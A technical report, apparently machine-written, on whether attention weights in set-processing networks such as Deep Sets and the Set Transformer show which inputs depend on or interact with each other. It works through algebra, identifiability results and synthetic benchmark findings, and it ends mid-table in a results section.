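# Do attention weights show which inputs depend on each other? Self-attention as explanation in networks that process sets

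## How attention works in networks that take sets

Self-attention is an operation in neural networks that rewrites every member of an input as a weighted average over all the members. The network computes new weights for each input, one for every ordered pair of members, and each weight sets how much the second member contributes to the new description of the first. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) built the transformer around this operation for machine translation, and today's language models descend from that design. The operation works just as well on data with no order, such as the cells in a tumour sample or the particles in a jet (a spray of particles from a high-energy collision).

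Self-attention also produces a table of weights. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Researchers in biology and physics have since read such tables as showing which cells, genes or particles matter to each other. Researchers disagree about how far the tables support that reading, partly because "matter to each other" can mean several different things.

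### Sets, and why order has to drop out

A set here is a collection of elements whose order doesn't matter and whose size can vary between examples. Each element is a vector, or list of numbers. In *SCALE* (2026), a system that predicts how cells respond to a perturbation, each example is a set of cells, and each cell is a long list of gene-expression levels. A computer has to store the cells in some order, but that order should not affect the prediction.

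Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, call a function f(x₁, …, xₙ) permutation invariant if reordering its inputs never changes its value. One of their examples is addition, since 3, 5 and 9 sum to 17 in any order. They trained a network on sets of at most ten digits, with only the total as a label, and then tested it on sets of up to 100. It generalised much better than recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time and so have to learn that order doesn't matter.

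Some networks return one output per element instead of one per set. The corresponding property for these networks is permutation equivariance, which means that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way.

The Deep Sets network has a very simple form:

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ), with the sum running over all x in X

One network, φ, encodes each element separately. The codes add up to a single vector, and a second network, ρ, turns that vector into the answer. Zaheer and colleagues proved that when the elements come from a countable universe, every permutation-invariant function has this form for some choice of φ and ρ. For real-valued elements, they could prove it only for sets of a fixed size, and the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) states in that case that the form can approximate the function arbitrarily closely. In *Learning Functions on Multiple Sets using Multi-Set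 Transformers* (2022), Selby, Rashid and colleagues cite a later proof that, to represent every such function, the summed vector needs at least as many entries as the largest set has elements.

Deep Sets can compute some functions that depend on combinations of elements, even though φ handles only one element at a time. Suppose a tumour is dangerous only if it contains cells of two cooperating kinds, a rule that *Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) uses to build synthetic test data. If φ marks each cell by kind, the sum counts the cells of each kind, and ρ only has to check that both counts are above zero. The network gets the rule right without ever comparing two cells. The usual complaint, repeated in *Graph Set Transformer* (2026), that Deep Sets throws away information about relationships because φ handles elements separately is therefore a bit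 too strong. It is better understood as a complaint that some functions of a set are hard to learn when the elements are combined only by a sum.

### One weight per element: attention pooling

A plain sum counts every element equally, which is a drawback when most of them are irrelevant. For example, a tissue slide may have one diagnosis and thousands of image patches, only a handful of which contain tumour. Learning from labelled sets (or "bags") whose elements have no labels is called multiple-instance learning. In the classical version, a bag is positive if at least one of its elements is positive.

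Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced the sum with a weighted average whose weights the network learns to compute. Write hₖ for the code of element k. Then

z = Σₖ aₖ hₖ, where aₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) and sₖ = w · tanh(M hₖ)

The matrix M and the vector w are learned, and sₖ is a score for element k. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Ilse and colleagues also wanted the weights to help explain the label. In a positive bag, high weights should ideally fall on the "key instances", the elements that trigger the label, so that a pathologist gets both a diagnosis and the regions that led to it.

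Like SCALE, *P2P* (2026) predicts responses to perturbation. It still uses this scheme to pool a population of cells, alongside an unweighted measure of how much the cells vary.

Attention pooling assigns one weight to each of the n elements and none to pairs of elements. The other elements affect the weight aₖ only through its denominator. Ilse and colleagues assume that the elements of a bag do not depend on each other. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) identifies this assumption as the method's most important limitation and adds self-attention to address it.

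### Self-attention, step by step

Take a set of elements x₁, …, xₙ and a single head, which is one of several copies of the operation that run side by side in a layer. Three learned matrices turn each element into three new vectors, its query, its key and its value vector:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

The dot product of one element's query with another's key gives a score for the ordered pair:

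sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the key vectors. Dot products of long vectors tend to come out large, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected of slowing training, hence the division. A softmax, the same exponentiate-and-divide step as in pooling, then turns scores into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

The attention matrix is the n-by-n table of these weights. Row i holds the weights on each element's contribution to element i, and they sum to one. The matrix is generally asymmetric because aᵢⱼ and aⱼᵢ come from different queries and keys, and each row is normalized separately.

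Because of that denominator, the weight on one element depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose element i has scores of 2, 0 and 0 with three elements. The first gets a weight of 0.79. If the third is replaced with an element that also scores 2, the weight on the first drops to 0.47, though neither i nor the first element has changed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in language models in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They can break a score down into parts, but the weight depends on all the scores, so an account of why a head attended to one position may also need to cover why it didn't attend to the others.

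The weights then mix the value vectors, and an output matrix, W_O, maps the mixture back into the space of the elements:

rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, and the head's output for element i is W_O rᵢ

The layer sums the outputs of all its heads and adds the total to the old xᵢ. This last addition, called the skip connection, carries each element's earlier description forward whatever the attention weights are. A small feed-forward network then processes each element separately, with some rescaling along the way, and the next layer repeats these steps on the result. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each of six encoder layers. For a single input set of 250 cells, a network of that size would produce 48 attention matrices containing three million weights in total.

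Textbook presentations glue the heads' results together and multiply by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and summing. In their form, what element j contributes to element i through one head is

aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

Each input j contributes a vector that depends only on j, multiplied by a single number, the attention weight. An attention map shows the weights but not the vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the whole product instead.

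These steps don't depend on the order of the elements. *MIST* (2026) shows in a proof that the queries, keys and values all permute together, so the outputs do too. A transformer for text must add a code for each word's position to tell one word order from another, but a transformer for sets leaves these codes out.

### The Set Transformer

In *Set Transformer*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) assembled these parts into a network for sets. Their stated aim was to "naturally encode pairwise- or higher-order interactions between elements in the set". One of their motivating examples was clustering, where the network receives points and must return the centres of the clusters. Two centres should not account for the same points, so the right position for each centre depends on where the others are. They found that networks with simple pooling fitted such data poorly.

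The basic unit is an attention block with two inputs, MAB(X, Y), which takes its queries from X and its keys and value vectors from Y. It includes the skip connection and the feed-forward step. The other blocks apply MAB to different choices of X and Y.

Full self-attention is MAB(X, X), in which every element attends to every element. The computation grows with the square of the set's size, which is a problem when a sample has tens of thousands of cells. A variant that needs less computation uses a few inducing points, which are m learned vectors I that stay the same for every input. First the inducing points attend to the set, H = MAB(I, X), and then the set attends to the result, MAB(X, H). For 10,000 cells and 50 inducing points, each head computes two tables of 500,000 weights instead of one with 100 million, and neither table contains cell-to-cell weights.

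The last block pools by attention, using one or more learned seed vectors as queries over the whole set. Each seed produces one summary vector. Lee and colleagues note that with one seed and one head, this is roughly the pooling of Ilse and colleagues. Where a task needs several related outputs, such as cluster centres, a further round of self-attention updates each summary using the others. A typical network stacks two self-attention blocks and pools at the end. Lee and colleagues prove that this network is permutation invariant and can approximate any permutation-invariant function.

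A network with learned attention was also tested on finding the largest number in a set, a task where a single element decides the answer. Its average error was 0.21, against 2.13 for a network that encodes elements separately and averages them. A network with the maximum built in did better, at 0.14. So learned attention came close to picking out the right element without having the maximum built in.

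Lee and colleagues reason that one self-attention block carries information about interactions between pairs of elements, and that stacking blocks captures higher-order interactions. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) supports this by writing out two stacked layers and finding terms that involve three elements at once. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proves that one layer of linear self-attention, a version without the softmax, can exactly represent any function that adds up effects over pairs, provided the vectors have at least as many entries as there are distinct kinds of element. These results establish that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them or that the attention matrix would then show which elements interact.

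Selby and colleagues write that transformers "explicitly model the relationship between pairs of elements". Their comparison with an older design, the relation network, suggests that this explicit model is limited. A relation network processes each pair with a small neural network that can return a whole vector about it, while self-attention computes only one number per head specifically for each pair.

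### What "i attends to j" might mean

Strictly, "element i attends to element j" means that aᵢⱼ is large in some head and some layer. People also use it to support at least four further claims, and "pairwise dependency" can mean any of them.

The most modest claim is one of transfer, that this head moved content from j to i in this layer. Elhage and colleagues regard moving information as the fundamental function of attention heads. But the head multiplies the weight by a vector, so a large weight moves almost nothing if the vector is close to zero.

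A claim of dependence is about the far end of the network. It holds that the final representation of i would have come out differently had j been different. Several layers lie in between. Content from j can reach i by way of a third element while aᵢⱼ stays tiny throughout, and a later layer can cancel what an earlier one brought in. (There is even a proof that attention can be present and have no effect at all.)

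Inputs i and j interact when together they change the network's prediction in a way that their separate effects do not account for. The rule about two kinds of tumour cell is an interaction, and Deep Sets can compute it without an attention matrix. Conversely, a network could have large attention weights between digits and still return their plain sum, which contains no interaction.

The strongest claim is about the world, for example that the two cells signal to each other or that one gene regulates the other. Many biologists want to learn facts of this kind, and Haab and colleagues mention the hope that attention could help uncover the mechanisms of disease and new targets for therapy. A fact about the network can support such a claim only if the network has also learned the real mechanism rather than some quirk of how a laboratory collected its samples.

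### Measuring importance and interaction

Two of these ideas need exact definitions, because experiments will have to measure them. Let f be the output of the network and X the full set. The importance of element i is the change when it goes missing:

f(X) − f(X without i)

The interaction between i and j takes four runs of the network:

f(X) − f(X without i) − f(X without j) + f(X without either)

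Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, explain why this works. If i and j do not interact, adding j has the same effect whether or not i is there, and the four terms cancel. Some small cases, with no other relevant elements in the set except in the first row:

| What f computes | With both | Without i | Without j | Without either | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
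| Sum of digits (i = 3, j = 5, one further digit, 9) | 17 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 if any cell is cancerous (both are) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 if both kinds of cell are present (one of each) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if exactly one kind is present (one of each) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of the sign, in which positive values indicate synergy and negative values indicate redundancy. This fits the second and third rows, but it fits the last row badly because those two cells cancel each other out, which is hardly redundancy.

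The answer also depends on which other elements are present, which is why Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, always describe an interaction in the presence of some other group. This can matter a great deal in large sets. The synthetic bags of Haab and colleagues hold 250 elements, and under the two-kinds rule about 75 of them belong to each kind. Removing any one pair leaves plenty of both kinds, so the four terms are 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 and every pair has an interaction of zero. Every single element also has an importance of zero, even though the rule is a textbook interaction.

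One option is to average the four-term difference over many smaller subsets of the remaining elements. The Shapley interaction index does this, using weights from cooperative game theory. There are far too many subsets to enumerate, so in practice one averages over a sample of them. Tsai and colleagues explain that the natural axioms that determine a unique measure of importance for individual features don't determine a unique measure for interactions. Several interaction indices exist, and they can disagree.

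We also have to decide what it means to run the network without an element. For text, Dhamdhere and colleagues replaced the word with a neutral stand-in, such as a vector of zeros. A set network can process the smaller set directly, but the softmax then redistributes the missing element's weight among the others.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attention map that highlights exactly the cells an immunologist would have picked is convincing, but it may still be a poor account of how the network reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning process. Their worst case is a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

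Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. They conclude that neither human judgement nor users' performance can establish faithfulness. They treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input were relevant, which should be tested, for example by deleting the highlighted parts and checking whether the output changes. They say that models that are supposedly interpretable by design need testing too, and give attention as their example.

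Such tests usually assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. The assumption is awkward for anyone studying interactions, because parts that interact do not, by definition, contribute independently.

Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible. An explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the model somewhere, and a determined critic can always find where. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between models, tasks or even inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds the condition that the check must be one the explanation could have failed.

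## What the mathematics allows an attention weight to show

Attention pooling followed by a linear readout is the simplest network in which attention weights could serve as an explanation. It has one layer and one weight per element, and a few lines of algebra give the exact effect of removing an element. Much of the difficulty with reading weights as explanations already appears in this network, although larger networks add complications. We can use algebra to examine the claims about transfer, dependence and interaction, which concern the network, but not to determine whether two real cells signal to each other.

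### Removing one element

Let aₖ be the weight on element k and hₖ its code. A linear readout multiplies the pooled vector by a learned vector u, and because the readout is linear, it makes no difference whether the network applies it before or after the averaging. So each element has a value cₖ = u · hₖ, which is a single number, and the output is

f(X) = Σₖ aₖ cₖ

Now take element i away. The other scores stay the same, since attention pooling computes each score from that element's own code. The softmax denominator shrinks, however, so every remaining weight grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − aᵢ). The new output is the weighted average of the remaining values, which I will call mᵢ here only as a label for "the average of the rest". The old output was aᵢcᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)mᵢ, and subtracting gives

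f(X) − f(X without i) = aᵢ (cᵢ − mᵢ)

The importance of an element is therefore its weight times the gap between its value and the average of the rest. Here is a set of three elements whose output is 2.0:

| Element | Weight | Value | Average of the rest | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 1 | 2.82 | −0.82 |
| Second | 0.45 | 1 | 2.82 | −0.82 |
| Third | 0.10 | 11 | 1.00 | +1.00 |

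Removing the first element raises the output to 2.82, and removing the third halves it to 1.0. The third element matters most even though it gets the least attention, and the weights don't show that the other two push the output down.

Under the formula, an element's importance is at most its weight times the spread of the values. In this kind of network, a low weight can therefore rule out a large effect if the spread is known, but a high weight does not show that the effect is large. The values here span 10, so a weight of 0.10 allows an importance of at most 1.0, which the third element reaches. The first element's weight of 0.45 allows up to 4.5, but its importance is far lower.

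The first two elements interact strongly, even though attention pooling encodes them separately and has no weight for any pair. The four-term difference from the previous section is 2 − 2.82 − 2.82 + 11, or about 7.36, which is larger than the output itself. The two elements interact because they share a fixed total weight with the third. Either one alone keeps the third element's share small, but removing both raises the output to 11.

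The same network still cannot learn the rule about two cooperating kinds of tumour cell, at least for a bag that holds just one cell of each kind. Each cell alone should give 0, and any weighted average of two zeros is 0, but the correct output for the pair is 1. So an interaction can be large in the four-term sense even in a network that cannot detect that two things occur together. A nonlinear readout of the whole pooled vector removes this obstacle, but then the removal formula is no longer exact.

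The same formula applies to a row of a self-attention layer, with value vectors in place of numbers, as long as the row doesn't belong to the missing element. It covers only one head's output in one layer and doesn't describe what later layers do to that output.

### Small changes and replaced words

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the counterpart of this formula for small changes to an element. Their model is a text classifier with one layer, several heads, a linear readout and no skip connection. It reads its answer from a special token added to every text. For each head, the gradient of the output with respect to element t has two parts. One tracks the change in t's value vector while its weight stays fixed. The other tracks the change in the weight itself, and it contains the factor

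aₜ (vₜ − Σₛ aₛ vₛ)

This is again a weight times a difference from an average, but the average now includes t. Both parts are proportional to aₜ, which helps explain why attention weights often correlate with gradients in shallow models. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may fail in deeper ones.

They also analysed LIME, a popular explanation method that replaces random words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts made of distinct words, they showed that LIME's score for a word is approximately one and a half times the readout of

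aₜvₜ − a′ₜv′ₜ

where the primed terms belong to the placeholder in the same position. If the readout ignores vₜ, the word's own term vanishes however large its weight is. The derivation treats the softmax denominator as roughly constant while words come and go, which suits a long padded text much better than a set of three elements.

In one of their examples, the model judges the sentiment of a sentence. Every method they tried marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but the attention weights ranked "popular" above it. Only LIME and one of the gradient methods showed that "questionable" counted against a positive verdict. Attention weights can't show this because they are never negative.

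Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and perturbations offer more insight than attention weights. That seems right for judging which inputs depend on each other, if the weights are used alone. But both their formulas consist of weights, value vectors and the readout, all of which anyone with access to the network can inspect. The results are therefore a better argument against looking at the weights alone than against using attention at all.

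### Two scores instead of one

LIME and many other explanation methods give each element one score. These scores can predict the effect of removing several elements only if the elements' contributions are additive. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that contributions in a transformer can't be additive, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

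The argument uses an input made of one repeated element. If that element contributes 2, an additive model outputs 2 for one copy, 4 for two and 6 for three. In a transformer, every head averages identical value vectors with weights that sum to one, so the average is the same however many copies there are. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the output doesn't change.

The proof assumes that the network has no codes for position. Leemann and colleagues treat this as a departure from practical language models, but it is the normal design for networks that process sets. They also tested three early transformer language models that do have position codes: BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. They trained these models on short texts drawn from a vocabulary of ten words, with labels that followed an additive rule. When they then fed the models the word "perfect" repeated several times, the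 outputs stayed almost constant, and extra layers did not help. Small fully connected networks learned the additive rule reasonably well.

As a replacement they propose a model called SLALOM, which gives every element two scores:

F(X) = Σᵢ aᵢ v(xᵢ), where the weights aᵢ are the softmax of the scores s(xᵢ)

This is the pooling network of the worked example. The value score v is the network's output for the element on its own, and s sets how much the element counts relative to the others. Leemann and colleagues call s "importance", but this report uses that word in a different sense, so s is called "strength" here. In the example, the third element has the highest value score and the lowest strength.

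If the network has this form, 2V − 1 runs are enough to recover both scores for every element in a vocabulary of V elements. Running the network on each element alone gives that element's value, and running it on two elements together gives their relative strength. For example, the first and third elements together produce 2.82, which is 18% of the way from 1 to 11, so their weights must be in the ratio 82 to 18.

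Real transformers only approximate this form, but when Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from a text, SLALOM predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method. On film reviews, the value scores had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the word scores of a simple word-counting classifier, while the strength scores had only 0.34. Both were about equally good at identifying the words that human annotators had highlighted in restaurant reviews. The strength score, which corresponds to an attention weight, indicates little about which way a word shifts the model's prediction.

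Leemann and colleagues also combine the two scores into one, v · exp(s), which they derive by gradually fading an element. Differentiating their fading formula directly gives a slightly different result, the weight times (value − current output). Subtracting the current output matters whenever that output is not close to zero. In the worked example, the combined score is positive for all three elements, although removing either of the first two raises the output.

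SLALOM gives each element the same two scores whatever else is in the set, so elements interact only by competing for weight. It describes dependence better than a single score does, but if a network had learned to recognise two kinds of cell together, SLALOM would miss that interaction.

### A network whose attention does nothing

The result of Leemann and colleagues seems to contradict the previous section, where the Set Transformer could approximate any permutation-invariant function, including sums. But a softmax network with no information about set size cannot tell one 5 from two 5s, so it cannot output 5 for the first and 10 for the second.

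The proof by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) in *Supplementary Material for Set Transformer* resolves the conflict. They show that softmax pooling can produce a mean, but to get a sum they replace the softmax in the pooling block with a function that does not normalise. The general theorem therefore covers a slightly different network from the softmax version they mostly used in experiments. For sets of one fixed size the difference disappears, because the sum is then a constant times the mean.

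In the other half of the proof, which matters more for reading attention maps, Lee and colleagues set the output matrix W_O to zero in every self-attention block. Every contribution aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ then becomes zero, so the network reduces to Deep Sets plus self-attention computations that don't affect its output.

The idle attention mechanism still computes queries, keys and attention weights. One could copy the first layer's query and key matrices from any trained network with the same input format, and the first attention map would match that network's exactly but not affect the output. A map alone therefore can't establish transfer, let alone dependence or interaction.

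This proof assumes hand-chosen parameters, and there is no reason to expect training to find them. Lee and colleagues add that self-attention was crucial in their experiments. On the task of counting the distinct characters in a set of images, a network without attention was right 44% of the time. Adding self-attention raised this to 57%, and adding attention pooling as well raised it to 60%. Attention clearly helped, but we can't tell from the accuracies whether the attention maps showed what it contributed.

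Training can also produce milder cases. According to Lopardo and colleagues, Wen and colleagues found that networks trained to match nested brackets can be highly accurate even when the attention pattern of one layer is nearly random.

### Different weights, same output

Even when the output matrix is not zero, some changes to the attention weights do not change the output. In the worked example, the first two elements have the same value, so the weights (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) both give an output of 2.0, and the output alone is not enough to tell which set the network used.

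In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that different attention weights can give the same output whenever there are enough elements, even if no two are alike. The value vectors form a matrix with n rows and d_v columns. If n is larger than d_v, the rows are linearly dependent, so some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, sums to zero. Adding those coefficients to a row of attention weights leaves the head's output unchanged.

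The altered row must also be a possible softmax output, with positive entries that sum to one. Fixing the sum removes one more degree of freedom, which leaves at least n − d_v − 1. Small enough changes keep the entries positive, because softmax weights are always above zero. So whenever n exceeds d_v + 1, infinitely many attention matrices give the same output.

Networks for sets easily reach this point. In one clustering experiment, Lee and colleagues gave their network between 100 and 500 points, and each head had value vectors of length 32. Every row of attention weights could therefore change in at least 67 directions without affecting the head's output, and in at least 467 when there were 500 points. This argument does not apply to their network for finding the largest number, which had at most ten elements and value vectors of length 16.

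The proof is clearer than its importance. The network computes one particular matrix, and researchers read that matrix directly instead of inferring it from the output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) also objects that the analysis ignores part of the problem, and it separates the step that computes the weights from the step that uses them. The objection has merit, since an alternative row is less troubling if no available queries and keys could have produced it.

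A problem remains for the claim about transfer. If two elements have identical value vectors, the head's output does not determine which one the content came from. With hundreds of elements and 32 value dimensions, the same ambiguity affects elements that look nothing alike, because different combinations of them can produce the same output.

### Keeping only the part that counts

Brunner and colleagues suggested splitting each row of weights into a part that cancels out when multiplied by the value vectors and a remainder, which they call effective attention. Only the remainder contributes to the output. In BERT, whose value vectors have 64 dimensions, effective and raw attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and became less correlated as the texts grew longer.

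Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, showed how to compute effective attention. They used the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to find the directions that the value matrix cancels, then subtracted the component of each row of the attention matrix along those directions. They compared raw and effective attention maps in BERT on five language tasks.

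BERT's raw maps often show vertical stripes, where nearly every token attends to a separator token that marks the end of a sentence. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of maps with only stripes fell from 28% to 12% under effective attention, while the share with block patterns, which may reflect relations within a sentence, rose from 5% to 33%. Weight on the separator dropped in four of the five tasks. Weight on the classification token did not drop, although Brunner and colleagues had expected it to, based on a single example.

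Sun and Marasović got these counts from an image classifier that earlier researchers had trained on raw attention maps. Effective attention can contain negative numbers and numbers above one, so the classifier was sorting a kind of map that was not in its training data. The drop in weight on the separator is better evidence because it does not depend on the classifier.

Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention because it is the part of the weights that contributes to the output. This is true by construction for a fixed input, but not when an element is removed. The rows (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) produce the same output, 2.0, and have the same effective attention, roughly (0.02, 0.02, 0.18). Removing the first element changes the output to 2.82 for the first row and 6.0 for the second. The discarded part of the weights therefore strongly affects the element's importance,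 even though it has no effect on the original output.

The separator token may be a case of this. An attention sink is an element that receives a lot of weight but contributes little content. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero. It adds nothing to the average, but removing it makes the contributions of the other elements ten times as large. Effective attention is therefore a reasonable tool for assessing the claim about transfer, but a poor one for assessing dependence or interaction.

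### An attempt to rescue the weights

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken. They want explanations that support statements like "had the weights been different, the prediction would have been different", which non-identifiability rules out. They also object that effective attention is hard to interpret because its weights need not be positive and sum to one.

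Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only the components of the weights that affect neither the output nor the weights' sum. Each row therefore still sums to one. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that its entries are never negative, but the proof fails. For three elements with values 0, 1 and 2 and weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the only direction to remove is (1, −2, 1), and removing it leaves weights of about 0.78, 0.33 and −0.11. The error is in the induction, which drops one element and applies the result for the smaller set. That result requires weights that sum to one, and the remaining weights no longer do.

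They also say the original argument never established that alternatives satisfying the softmax constraints exist, but Brunner and colleagues devote a separate part of their proof to this.

Naim and Asher ran three experiments on four text-classification datasets, using networks with a single attention layer between older kinds of encoder and decoder instead of full transformers:

- They replaced the attention weights with efficient attention, and the predictions barely changed. The algebra guarantees this, so it is mainly a check on the computation.
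- They took alternative weights that another group had trained to give similar predictions, and found that the efficient versions were close when the predictions were close. On the smallest dataset, where the predictions differed more, the efficient versions did too.
- They replaced each weight a with 1 − a, and the predictions shifted much more. But for n elements the new weights sum to n − 1, so unless something rescales them, this also inflates everything the attention layer passes on. A shift in the predictions is then unsurprising.

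They are right about a narrower point, that two different efficient matrices always give different head outputs for the same input once the idle directions are removed. Effective attention also has this property. It restores a one-to-one link between the weights and what a head passes on, so it concerns transfer. Later layers can still discard the difference between two head outputs. The two rows in the worked example also still share one efficient version, although they respond differently to removal.

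### Pairs, triples and a table of pairs

An attention matrix has one entry per ordered pair of elements, which suggests that the network computes something about pairs. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) tests how far this goes with two tasks on whole numbers, where sums wrap around at some number M, like hours on a clock. In the pair task, the network must output, for each element, whether adding some other element gives zero. In the triple task, it must output whether adding some two elements does.

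A single small head can solve the pair task. It places each number on a circle, with queries and keys of length three built from sines and cosines, so that the score for i and j is proportional to

cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ) / M)

The attention score is largest exactly when the two numbers sum to zero. Every real element has a value of one, and an extra blank element has a value of zero and always gets the top score. If an element has no match, nearly all its weight goes to the blank and the output is close to zero. If it has matches, they share the weight with the blank and the output is at least about a half. In this construction, large weights between real elements mark the matching pairs and nothing else, which is what people hope an attention matrix will show.

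*InfoFlow* (2026) defines a target function that computes a number for every pair of elements and returns the smallest. It proves that this function is hard for one attention layer and easy for two layers with one head each. The output depends on which pair has the smallest number, but there may not be a single table of attention weights that shows that pair.

For the triple task, Sanford and colleagues prove that in a single layer, the number of heads times the vector length times the bits of precision must grow almost in proportion to the number of elements. In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, each hold half of the elements. A head computes a weighted average, so Alice can summarise her half in a few numbers and Bob can finish the calculation. With a small layer, they could therefore find the answer by exchanging far fewer bits than there are elements. But on some inputs the answer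 depends on whether their two halves contain a match, and finding that out takes about as many bits as there are elements.

This bound holds for worst-case inputs, however powerful the feed-forward networks are. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about small single layers with a different method. Sanford and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that deeper transformers also need to be large. They show that two small layers can solve the problem on the restricted inputs used to prove the bound. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) goes too far in saying that attention "cannot capture" correlations among triplets, because the theorem concerns only the size of one layer.

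Attention can also have a weight for every triple, and Sanford and colleagues prove that one small unit of this kind solves the task. However, *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) reports that in small, shallow networks trained on sets of 16 numbers, a design that stores a vector for every pair did better than both ordinary attention and attention over triples.

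Ordinary attention can handle triples easily when the data have some structure, but its maps are hardest to interpret in these cases. In one variant, the two partners of an element are always next to each other. The first layer adds each number to its neighbour's, and the second layer matches each element with one of these sums. A large weight from i to j in the second layer then reflects a relation among i, j and j's neighbour, but no separate entry shows the neighbour's role. Brunner and colleagues raise the general problem that attention beyond the first layer connects mixtures of inputs, while people label the rows and columns with single words.

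In another variant, all three members of a triple lie within a fixed distance of each other, and one layer is enough. Each element attends equally to every element in its neighbourhood. The value vectors put each neighbour's number in a separate slot, so averaging keeps the numbers separate, and the feed-forward network checks every triple. The function is a three-way interaction, but the attention map is the same flat band for every input, whether or not it contains such a triple.

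## Tests on data where the true answer is known

Algebra can show that an attention map may mislead, but not how often training produces a misleading one. Researchers can investigate this by generating data from a known rule, training a network on the data and comparing its attention weights with the rule.

If the attention weights don't match the true dependencies, either the network failed to learn the rule or it learned the rule in a way that the weights don't show. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates these cases for other explanation methods by applying each method first to the true function and then to models fitted to noisy samples from it. The first step isn't possible for attention weights, because the true function has none, so the next best check is the network's accuracy. If its predictions are as good as the rule allows, the mismatch isn't due to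 a failure to learn the rule.

### Picking out the relevant elements

Haab and colleagues ran this kind of test on networks with attention pooling. Each bag contained 250 elements of up to three kinds, and kind 0 was always irrelevant. Under the simple label, a bag was positive if it contained any element of kind 1. Under the AND label, it had to contain both kind 1 and kind 2, and under the XOR label, it had to contain exactly one of those two kinds.

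They combined each label with three types of data:

- Gaussian data, where each element is four random numbers centred on one of three points.
- Images of handwritten digits, where 3s are kind 1, 9s are kind 2 and all other digits are irrelevant.
- Single-cell data, where each element is a real breast tumour cell described by 27 protein measurements. The relevant kinds are two clusters of basal cells, which indicate more dangerous tumours.

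For each of the nine combinations, Haab and colleagues searched over settings such as layer sizes and learning rates, kept the five configurations with the best validation accuracy, and retrained each one 100 times from different random starting points. They then used the AUROC to measure how well the attention weights in positive bags identified the relevant elements. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant element gets a larger weight than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They counted an attention map as bad if it scored about 0.65 or less.

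| Data | Label | Mean AUROC | Correlation with accuracy | Bad maps, one network | Bad maps, 20 networks, same settings | Bad maps, 20 networks, mixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Simple | 0.75 | n/a | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian | AND | 0.59 | 0.50 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian | XOR | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | Simple | 0.80 | −0.03 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
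| Digits | AND | 0.69 | −0.01 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 0.12 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | Simple | 0.76 | n/a | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 0.07 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
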